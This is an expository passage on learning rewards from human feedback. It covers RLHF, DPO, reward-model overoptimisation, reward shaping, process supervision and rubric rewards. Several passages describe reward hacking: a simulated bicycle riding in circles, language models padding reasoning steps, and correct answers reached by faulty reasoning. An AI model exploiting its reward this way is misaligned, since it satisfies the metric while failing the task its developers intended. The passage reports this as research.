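COACH learns only while someone is rating it. That is fine for a behaviour that takes two minutes to teach, but Christiano and colleagues wanted to train agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They used people's judgements to train a reward model, which could then supply rewards for practice that nobody watched. Their method repeats the following steps:

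1. The agent attempts the task, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more predicted reward.
2. The software picks pairs of short clips from these attempts.
3. A person watches each pair and chooses the better clip, calls them equal or says that they can't be compared. The software discards pairs of the last kind.
4. The designers' software retrains the reward model to fit all the choices so far, and the agent continues with the updated rewards.

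To fit the reward model, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and turns scores into probabilities of preference. Let R₁ and R₂ be the predicted rewards of the two clips, summed over their steps. Then:

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the sums are 3 and 2, the exponentials are about 20.1 and 7.4, and the probability is 20.1 / 27.5, or 73%. Only the difference matters, so sums of 103 and 102 also give 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%. Similarly, the gap between two players' chess ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

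Training fits the model to people's choices with the same logarithmic loss as in behaviour cloning. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second, so an unexpected choice changes the model more. People also sometimes press the wrong button, even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which lowers the 73% to 71% and caps predictions at 95%.

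The formula is closely related to maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that an expert takes a route with probability proportional to exp(R). With only two routes to choose from, that assumption gives the same formula. But with comparisons, the designers choose which routes to offer, so they can ask about the kitchen directly instead of waiting for the corridor to close. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the data and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. This method was crude, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing clips at random.

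One weakness of the formula is that it assumes people judge clips by the reward collected in them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a finding by Knox and colleagues (2022) that regret, roughly the return lost by not acting optimally, predicts people's choices better. For example, two clips of the robot in a corridor both earn zero under the original reward, but a person who knows the building will prefer the one in which it is heading for the correct lift. The fitted model will then tend to reward heading for that lift, which may speed up learning.

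### Robots and video games

Christiano and colleagues first tried the method on tasks that already had a reward function. They hid this function from the agent and used it only to measure success. They then taught three behaviours for which they had no reward function.

| Task | Comparisons by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Close to training on the true reward |
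| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most, but often below training on the true reward |
| One-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Two-legged robot moving on one leg | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | Stayed level for much of the time |

At four seconds each, 700 comparisons take about 47 minutes. Each Atari game needed about five hours of a person's time, which would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25. The researchers estimate that the reward model cut the amount of human feedback by a factor of about a thousand.

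In a few cases, the agent learned more from people's choices than from the true reward. In the racing game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, but the contractors preferred any clip that showed it getting closer to doing so. But in Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

Comparisons also worked much better than numerical scores on the simulated robots, where the size of the rewards varied a lot. On Atari, neither was consistently better. These tests generated both kinds of feedback from the true reward, so they don't measure how well people give scores. However, Christiano and colleagues did find that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

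The results with real people come from single runs, and the researchers themselves gave the feedback for two of the robot tasks and all three new behaviours. The backflip is still striking, because it is unclear how anyone would write a reward function for it and it would be hard to demonstrate with a joystick.

### Language models

The same method later became a standard way to train chatbots. The office robot's state, action and attempt correspond to the text so far, the next word-piece and the complete response. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors and trained the model in three stages:

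1. The contractors wrote good responses to some of about 13,000 training prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. (Ranking four responses gives six comparisons.)
3. The model practised on about 31,000 further prompts with the reward model supplying the rewards, and no human labels.

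The pipeline uses demonstrations to find a reasonable starting policy and comparisons to improve it. The contractors preferred responses from the largest InstructGPT model to those from GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, 21% of InstructGPT's responses contained invented information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

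Training on the learned reward alone made the model worse at some standard tests, including translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced this decline by continuing some of GPT-3's original training alongside it. The contractors who judged the model had also supplied the preferences used to train it, which could have biased the results in its favor, but a separate group preferred it to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

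Present practice has kept the comparisons but often dropped the separate reward model. To see how this is possible, suppose a developer wants high reward r without moving too far from the starting policy π₀. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the responses y that the new policy π produces. If the developer subtracts λ times this divergence from the reward, the best policy satisfies:

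π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ)

This can be rearranged to give the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = λ ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant for each prompt

The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt go into the Bradley-Terry formula, so developers can fit the policy directly to people's choices. This method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). If λ is 1 and training has doubled the probability of one response and halved that of the other, the policy implies an 80% chance that people prefer the first.

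Developers can also leave the policy unchanged and use a reward model to pick the best of several responses. The reward model can be a language model that writes out its judgement. For mathematics and programming, developers often use software to check results and reward correct ones, without collecting preferences.

### Optimising a learned reward too far

A reward model only predicts what people would choose, and training against it favours responses it scores too highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the consequences. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of responses, then optimised a language model against the smaller models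 and tracked the gold reward.

It rose at first and then fell, while the score from the smaller model kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

best of n responses: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the gold reward from choosing the best of n responses would peak at d = 2.5, or an n of about 1,400, where it would be 1.25 standard deviations above its starting level. At n = 60,000 it would fall to about 1.16, even though the reward model would give the chosen responses higher scores than at any smaller n. Gao and colleagues devised the best-of-n formula using values up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000.

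Random errors in the reward model would not be enough to explain the fall. If its score were true quality plus independent noise, both with bell-shaped distributions of equal variance, half of any apparent improvement would be real, so quality would rise more slowly than the score but wouldn't fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

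Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from training but did not over-optimise sooner. The gold model is a convenient substitute for people, but it leaves out cases where people prefer a response that only looks right.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with quality measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's responses to those in the dataset. Correcting for response length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes over-optimisation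 in all the main ways of using comparisons, including picking the best of several responses.

A fall is not inevitable, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores every response too highly by the same amount. The model still ranks the responses correctly, so optimising it does no harm. The damage depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that training selects.

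Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the number of comparisons affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of possible responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, so the comparisons cannot help anyone find a response better than the best of those. If a fraction p of all responses are relevant to a given prompt and K is the maximum KL divergence, then:

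gain in true quality ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

They tested the predicted growth with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold reward rose almost linearly with √ln M, which accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. A line in ln M fitted the smallest model's results almost as well, but a line in M fitted badly. Over this 500-fold increase in M, √ln M grows by only about 40%, so very large amounts of extra labelling bring modest gains. The experiment used simulated labels and selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy. It also added new prompts along with the comparisons, so it doesn't show what more comparisons on the same prompts would achieve.

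### Fresh comparisons and penalties

Collecting comparisons throughout training is the most direct defence against a reward model that overrates strange behaviour, because people then see the behaviour and can mark it down. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up the same rally indefinitely.

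Gao and colleagues estimated that if a developer divides reinforcement learning into k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each, the final gold reward rises by βd ln k. Going from one stage to four therefore adds as much as going from four to sixteen. They assumed, without testing it, that α and β stay the same from stage to stage, and the benefit cannot keep growing indefinitely as the stages become shorter. Experts also have to remain available throughout training, which reduces the time they save. Even InstructGPT's comparisons came mostly from models that had completed only its first training stage.

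A penalty on KL divergence needs no extra labels, and the calculation behind DPO already includes one. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect on true quality as stopping early. For a given distance from the starting policy, the gold reward was the same with or without it. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, a penalty can prevent true quality from falling but cannot raise its peak, and the developer still has to decide how strong to make the penalty. A rough guide from Aouad and colleagues' theory is to let K grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons would justify increasing K by about 2.3.

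### Graded ratings

Another response is to get more information from each judgement. A comparison provides at most one bit, and someone shown two terrible clips can only call them equal. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, ask people to sort clips into ordered classes such as bad, neutral and good. Their method, R4, repeatedly takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted return and compares the ranks with the classes:

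loss = average of (predicted rank − class)²

Suppose three clips belong to classes 1, 2 and 0, but the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. In practice, the software smooths the ranks, because ordinary ranks jump between whole numbers and give training no direction in which to improve.

R4 uses only the order of the classes, so raters don't need to use numbers consistently. The classes can also change during training. Early on, the rater can distinguish several grades of bad behaviour, which later merge into one as the agent improves. This allows for some of the shifting standards seen in the virtual dog experiment.

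Kharyal and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the reward functions that minimise the loss are exactly those that put the classes in the right order. One assumption, that people never put a clip in the wrong class, is unrealistic. The guarantee also doesn't cover clips outside the dataset, where most of the harm from over-optimisation occurs.

With simulated feedback on six robot tasks, R4 learned faster than all four alternatives on three tasks and reached higher final returns on four tasks. Three of the alternatives used comparisons. Each method received the same number of judgements, so a person would have to watch twice as many clips for the comparison methods.

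Kharyal and colleagues also recruited eight people, who gave 100 ratings for each task they worked on. The participants used from 4 to 12 classes and often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards. R4 still learned faster than an earlier rating method, and the participants put their workload at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. The human study did not test a method that learns from comparisons, so it does not show whether 100 ratings from a real person are more useful than 100 comparisons.

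## The case for intermediate rewards

An office robot that earns a point only for delivering a parcel scores zero whether it drops the parcel at the last door or spins in its charging dock. Advocates of intermediate rewards want these two attempts to score differently. If the robot also earns a reward for reaching the lift and another for reaching reception, it can learn from failed errands, and the timing of the rewards shows which moves mattered. But badly designed rewards can teach the wrong behaviour, as happened in a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle.

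### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. This is hard to learn from a reward at the goal alone, because the agent has to balance and find its way at the same time. They used shaping, an idea from behavioural psychology in which the trainer rewards progress towards the desired behaviour. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it received a reward on the part of each lap that took it closer to the goal.

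The learning algorithm had worked correctly, since circling was a good way to collect points under that reward. Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a few numbers in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The bicycle loses 1 point for every move, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and earns a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward therefore gains 2 points and a move back loses 1, so going forward and back gains 1. A bicycle that repeats this for long enough earns more than it would by reaching the goal.

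The office robot can exploit a checkpoint in the same way. Suppose it gets a reward of 0.1 each time it enters the right office, and that leaving and re-entering takes four moves. Ten rounds take 40 moves and earn 1, as much as delivering the parcel, and a hundred rounds earn 10. If the number of steps is unlimited, the robot can collect any amount of reward this way.

### Potential-based shaping

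Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that rules out such loops. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, to indicate how promising it is. When the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives the following in addition to its ordinary reward:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ. If γ is 1, there is no discounting and the bonus is just the change in potential. The bonuses then add up to zero over any path that returns to its starting state, just as a walker who returns to the starting point has gone down exactly as far as up.

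Over a whole attempt, nearly all the terms cancel. For three moves that take the agent from s₀ to s₃, the discounted bonuses add up to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Only the potentials of the first and last states remain. Designers set the potential to zero at the end of an attempt, however it ended, which leaves −Φ(s₀) whatever route the agent takes. (In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks the last term towards zero.) The agent can't choose where it starts, so the bonus changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

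The same calculation works from any state along the way. If Q is the expected return after action a in state s, and Q′ is the expected return once the bonus is included, then:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The bonus lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so it cannot change which action is best. As Klassen notes, the identity holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal. This matters because agents rarely learn an optimal policy.

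For the office robot, the designer could set the potential to 0.8 in the corridor outside the office and 0.9 inside. Without discounting, the robot gains 0.1 when it enters and loses 0.1 when it leaves, so a round trip adds up to zero. With γ at 0.99 and one move in each direction, the robot gains 0.091 by entering and loses 0.108 by leaving, for a total of about −0.016 after the second move is discounted. It would lose the same amount by standing in the corridor for two steps, so it gains nothing by going back and forth.

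Another mistake is to reward the agent for being in a good state instead of for getting there. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares two ways of using the same function Φ in robotics. Direct shaping gives the agent the value of Φ at every step, while potential-based shaping rewards the improvement in Φ. If the office robot received 0.9 for every step it spent inside the office, it could collect a high total reward by waiting there with the parcel and never putting it down.

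Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For any bonus that depends on the state, the action and the next state but is not potential-based, there is some task in which it makes a worse policy look best. So unless the designer knows more about the task, the potential-based form is the only one guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, traces an earlier form of the main result to Porteus (1975) and points out that the converse rests on an assumption about which transitions between states are possible. Other bonuses can therefore be harmless in a particular building. For example, a designer who knows that the office door locks behind the robot can safely reward it for going in.

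### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem guarantees that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but not that the agent will learn that policy faster. Suppose the designer chooses a potential that rises as the robot gets closer to the desk where the parcel must go. The robot starts upstairs and has to ride down to reception to fetch the parcel, so this potential penalises it for every move on the way down. Fetching the parcel is still the best policy, but the robot may take longer to learn it than it would without any bonus.

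This is because, by the identity above, Q-learning estimates that start at zero in the task with the bonus correspond to estimates that start at Φ(s) in the original task. The robot therefore starts with better estimates if the potential is good, but has to unlearn errors if it is bad.

Some learning methods gain very little even from a good potential. REINFORCE adjusts the policy according to the return that followed each move. The bonuses for intermediate states cancel over an errand, which protects the optimal policy but also removes any lasting credit for getting close. Every failed errand therefore has a return of −Φ(s) from state s onwards, whichever move the robot made there, so the adjustments cancel out on average. A good potential helps methods such as Q-learning that learn from each move and its immediate result.

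The ideal potential of a state is the best return the agent could still achieve from it. With this potential, moves on the best route score zero on average and all others score less, so the agent can choose the best move by looking only one step ahead. A designer who knew these values would already have nearly solved the task, so Ng and colleagues used rough estimates. One of their tasks was a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 and a fifth of the moves go in a random direction. They estimated the number of steps remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, since a typical attempt to move forward makes about 0.8 steps of progress.

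Another task required the agent to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal. They estimated the remaining cost from the number of subgoals completed, assuming that the agent was halfway to the next one. In the errand example, a robot that has finished three of its ten sub-tasks would have an estimated (10 − 3 − 0.5)/10 × 100, or 65, steps left. This potential does reward the trip down to reception. They report that potentials based on distance and subgoals can cut learning time substantially, so an expert's estimate does not have to be exact to be useful.

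### Judging the steps of a language model

When a language model solves a maths problem, its steps are lines of written reasoning. Nobody has a simple formula for the potential of a half-finished solution, but a person can read each line and say whether it is correct. Advocates of this kind of process supervision hope it will produce more right answers, because the feedback identifies where the reasoning went wrong, and reduce the number of right answers reached by bad reasoning.

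*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. The DeepMind team trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with whole-number answers. Annotators read the model's attempts next to a reference solution and marked the first major mistake. Steps before it counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. After cleaning, there were 9,856 step labels on 1,560 attempts.

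The researchers used these labels to train a process-supervised reward model, which predicts after each step whether the solution so far is correct. They used labels from an answer key to train an outcome-supervised reward model, which predicts whether the final answer will be right. They also trained some policies to copy human-written solutions, which counts as process supervision because the model sees every step. Other policies started with only five worked examples and were then trained to get the final answer right. In the table, a reasoning error means at least one wrong step in a solution whose final answer is correct.

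| How the policy learned | How software chose among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice for the final answer | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Copying human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Practice for the final answer | Outcome-supervised model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Copying human solutions | Outcome-supervised model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
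| Copying human solutions | Process-supervised model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Copying, then practice for the outcome-supervised model | Outcome-supervised model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Copying, then practice for the process-supervised model | Process-supervised model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Rewarding only the final answer worked almost as well as imitating human demonstrations when judged by final answers alone, and it needed only one to four tokens of human input per problem instead of hundreds. But it led to far more faulty reasoning. In one example, the model worked out that a man uses 6 face masks a day, stated that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied by 2 to get the correct answer of 12 for two days.

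The last two rows weaken the case for intermediate rewards, because training on human step labels brought no clear advantage over training on the answer key. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome-supervised model's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77%. They suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for the model than working out the whole answer, and warn that this may not carry over from maths to other subjects, where bad behaviour can produce good results. The comparison is also imperfect, because the process-supervised model began with the outcome-supervised model's parameters, and the figures for reasoning errors come from only 200 solutions per policy, on which the annotators often disagreed.

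The following year, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reported that process supervision clearly outperformed outcome supervision. The OpenAI team used models based on GPT-4, a harder set of competition-style problems called MATH, and far more labels. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. The final training set had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Including discarded labels, the team collected nearly 1.1 million, which would take about 3,000 hours at ten seconds each.

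To use that time well, the researchers mostly showed people solutions that had wrong answers but high ratings from the current reward model. The model must have rated at least one step in each of these solutions incorrectly. In a simulated test, choosing solutions this way was as effective as having about 2.6 times as much labelled data.

The reward model's score for a solution is the probability that every step is correct, which it calculates by multiplying the probabilities for the individual steps. A single doubtful step can therefore lower the score sharply. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of about 82%, but if one of them drops to 30%, the score falls to about 25%.

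Lightman and colleagues then generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and used the reward models to select one solution per problem. The process-supervised model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. The outcome-supervised model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer, and it fell further behind the process-supervised model as the number of solutions increased. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions per question, the process-supervised model scored 72.9%, the outcome-supervised model 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

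The two large reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment in which only the type of label varied. Their large process-supervised model supplied the labels in place of human labellers. They compared step labels with two versions of outcome supervision. One used an answer key, which approves solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. The other used outcome labels from the large model, which avoid most of these errors. Step labels beat both, but the gap was smaller against the large model's outcome labels. Lightman and colleagues consider that comparison more relevant because they think the MATH dataset exaggerates the problem of correct answers reached by bad reasoning, though they leave readers to decide which is fairer. It is also the more demanding test of their claim. However, a developer without step labels would have only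 the answer key, so the larger gap is more realistic for that developer.

Lightman and colleagues think their result differs from that of Uesato and colleagues because of the scale of the labelling. In their own data, a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and step labels did better when both sets were large.

These results concern selecting among existing solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed instead of training it by reinforcement learning. A reward model that selects well may still be over-optimised once it supplies the rewards for training, as Gao and colleagues' reward models were.

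*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that a model trained to maximise the sum of its step scores could earn a very high return by repeating unnecessary steps. Twenty harmless steps scored 0.9 each earn twice as much as ten. One remedy, Delta, rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. The intermediate scores cancel, much as they do in potential-based shaping, so padding cannot raise the total without limit. Another remedy, Clip, gives most steps zero and only bad steps a negative reward. This removes the incentive to pad but could encourage a model to write as little as possible. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists overly short reasoning among the common ways in which models exploit their rewards.

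Uesato and colleagues' own method did not sum the scores. At each step, their software generated 96 possible next lines and continued from the one with the highest score. It then trained the policy on the finished solutions. Because the software compared each line only with alternatives for the same step, adding extra lines did not increase the reward.

Another argument for process supervision concerns users' preferences rather than accuracy. An assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction could gain by steering them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If people judge each action on its own merits, an action's score doesn't rise when it later changes users' preferences. However, this requires judges who understand the actions. For example, engineers can score a computer chip's layout by its area and power consumption without knowing how to design one, but judging each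 design decision takes an expert.

### Step labels without human judges

Developers have since automated step labeling. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) gives the example of Math-Shepherd, which trains a step-level reward model for mathematical reasoning on automatic labels. The usual method uses rollouts, in which the model finishes a partial solution many times and software checks the answers.

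Suppose a solution has six steps. After each of the first five, the software has the model complete the solution 16 times. If the numbers of correct answers are 10, 11, 10, 2 and 2, the solution probably went wrong at the fourth step. Developers can use the share of successes as a graded label, or mark a step as good if any completion from it succeeds. The 80 completions take computing time but no expert time beyond the answer key.

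The share of successes estimates V, the expected return from a given state, when a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The drop from 10 in 16 to 2 in 16 means the fourth step has an advantage of about −0.5. Rollout labels are therefore rough versions of both the ideal rating in COACH and a useful potential for shaping. Uesato and colleagues used a much noisier form of the same idea for their outcome-supervised model, labelling every step with the result of a single completion.

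Rollouts measure whether a step is promising for the model that completes it, not whether the step is correct. A sound but difficult approach gets a low score if the model can't carry it through, and a false statement gets a high score if the model usually ignores it. Automatic labels therefore still help locate mistakes, but they provide much less assurance than a person's approval of the reasoning. They also require an answer that software can check, which most open-ended questions don't have.

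### Rubrics as rewards

For such questions, an expert can write a rubric, a list of things that a good response should do. This takes less work than judging every line, and a language model can then apply the rubric to as many responses as training requires. The reward is intermediate in the sense that a response can earn partial credit, though with most rubrics it still comes only after the response is finished.

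Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested the idea at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, on questions in medicine and science. Each question had its own rubric of 7 to 20 items. If item j has weight wⱼ, and cⱼ is 1 when the response satisfies it and 0 otherwise, the simplest version of the reward is:

reward = (sum of wⱼcⱼ) / (sum of wⱼ)

"Rubrics as Rewards" gave essential rubric items a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and the avoidance of common errors 0.9. Suppose a medical question has one item of each kind, and a response misses only the important one. Its reward is the weight of the items it met divided by the total weight, which is 2.2/2.9, or about 0.76. An alternative version, which did better overall, showed the judging model the whole rubric and asked for a single mark out of ten. The weighted sum is easier to inspect because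 it shows which items the response missed.

The best version of rubric-based training improved scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, by up to 31% in relative terms over a weak alternative, training on marks from a judge that had no rubric. In a separate test on 1,000 HealthBench questions, a model trained with such a judge scored 23.9%, one whose judge also saw a reference answer scored 31.7%, and one trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9%. A model trained to copy expert answers scored 20.4%. Using a single generic rubric for all questions also did poorly, because it didn't cover what each question required.

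Language models, rather than experts, wrote most of these rubrics, using reference answers. The generated rubrics worked about as well as human-written ones, which led to a score of 34.8%. Without the reference answers, the score fell to 32.0%, so expert knowledge still mattered even when experts didn't write the rubrics. HealthBench marks responses against rubrics written by doctors, which probably favours a model trained on rubrics. A relative gain of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions suggests that the model learned more than how to satisfy a checklist, though this gain is much smaller.

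Partial credit has a particular benefit for the training algorithm that Gunjal and colleagues used, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation

If all the answers to a question get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often this happens when each answer either passes or fails. If each of eight answers has a 10% chance of passing, the probability that they all pass or all fail is 0.1⁸ + 0.9⁸, or 43%.

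Researchers at the investment company Vanguard trained a small model to rewrite questions so that a search engine finds better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria, checked it against grades they had set aside, and combined its scores with a measure of whether the search found the answer. This combined reward varied within 44% of groups of rewrites, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward, and search results improved by up to 6.7%.

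A hundred graded examples require very little work from experts. However, the experiment used general-knowledge questions with known answers, and the method is meant for a different setting. Only 18% of groups failed completely under the pass-or-fail reward. If that figure describes the same training as the 6.5%, about three-quarters of the groups must have succeeded every time, so most of the missing variation came from easy questions rather than the near-misses that partial credit is meant to reward.

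Near-misses are more common in tasks that require a long series of actions, and rubrics for these tasks can reward steps as well as results. In *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, which Scale published in April 2026, Dumitru, Rane and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, to use software such as calendars, databases and customer records. The training set had 3,000 tasks, each with its own rubric, and the reward was the share of essential items that the model completed. If the model completed three of five essential steps, it earned 0.6, where a check for full success would have given it zero.

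On the MCP Atlas benchmark, the average share of rubric items covered rose from 23.5% to 30.4%. The pass rate rose from 15.8% to 31.9% when passing required half of the rubric, and from 7.7% to 17.3% when it required three-quarters. The trained model also repeated fewer calls to the same tool and usually declared the task finished, whereas the original model often continued until it reached the step limit.

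Dumitru and colleagues argue that rewarding only the final result would have taught the model nothing from the 85% or more of attempts that did not fully succeed, and that rewarding only steps would have encouraged it to carry out the steps without regard to the result. Both claims are plausible, but the article reports no training run with either alternative. Its figures show that training on these tasks helped, but not how much of the improvement came from partial credit. Scale sells this kind of training data and ends the article by inviting enquiries about the dataset, so an independent comparison with outcome-only training would be more useful than another before-and-after result from Scale.

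## The case for specifying sub-tasks

A receptionist may be unable to steer the office robot but still know the errand's ten sub-tasks and their order. Advocates of specifying sub-tasks want to use this kind of knowledge. They also argue that short tasks are easier to learn, since a robot moving at random will occasionally complete a ten-step sub-task but almost never the whole 100-step errand.

When designers give "reach the lift" its own sub-policy, instead of only rewarding the robot for getting there, the robot can practise that part separately and reuse it on the way back. The designers can also replace the sub-policy without retraining the rest.

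### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) gave the standard definition of such a building block, which they called an option. It has three parts:

- a starting condition, which is the set of states where the agent may begin the option
- a sub-policy, which picks the moves while the option is running
- an ending condition, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state.

The robot may start "ride down" when it is in the lift upstairs. The sub-policy presses the buttons, and the option ends when the doors open on the ground floor.

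A meta-controller can learn to choose between options with a small change to Q-learning. If option o starts in state s, runs for k steps and ends in state s′, the estimate Q(s, o) moves towards:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r_k + γᵏ × (highest estimate for any option in s′)

With ten working options, the robot makes ten decisions per errand instead of 100. Its first decision therefore starts to look better than the alternatives after about ten successes, compared with about 100 for the first move. The starting conditions also narrow the search by limiting which options are available at each decision. If two are available on average, the robot has only 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, sequences to try.

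This assumes that the sub-policies already work. Le, Jiang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* that researchers working on options often make this assumption and study only how to choose between the options. But the sub-policies are the hard part for a receptionist who can't operate the robot.

### Six kinds of query

Le and colleagues wanted the agent to learn both levels together. In their set-up, each sub-policy runs until its sub-task ends or it reaches a limit on steps, and the meta-controller then picks again. The expert can help in six ways:

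| Query | What the expert does | Cost on the errand |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate | Performs the errand and marks where each sub-task begins | 100 moves and 10 names |
| Label the sub-tasks | Names the right sub-task at each point where the agent chose one | 10 |
| Label one sub-task's moves | Gives the right move at each step of that sub-task | 10 |
| Inspect one sub-task | Decides whether the agent completed it | 1 |
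| Label the full attempt | Gives the right move at every step, ignoring sub-tasks | 100 |
| Inspect the full attempt | Decides whether the errand succeeded | 1 |

The estimates of expert time rest on their assumption that labelling time is proportional to the number of labels, while an inspection takes a fixed time because the expert only has to look at the final state. Seeing that a robot has reached the lift is much easier than labelling every move on the way there. Ordinary "flat" DAgger, which ignores sub-tasks, relies on labels for the full attempt.

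The simplest method in this framework is hierarchical behaviour cloning. The expert gives demonstrations with the sub-tasks marked. Each sub-policy then learns from the segments for its sub-task, and the meta-controller learns the order of the sub-tasks.

### Guided DAgger

Their main algorithm, hierarchically guided DAgger, uses inspections to decide which moves are worth labelling. The published version has 21 lines, which amount to the following steps:

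1. Create an empty dataset for the meta-controller and another for each sub-task (line 1).
2. Collect some demonstrations and train both levels by hierarchical cloning (line 2).
3. Start a new attempt with an empty record (lines 3 to 5).
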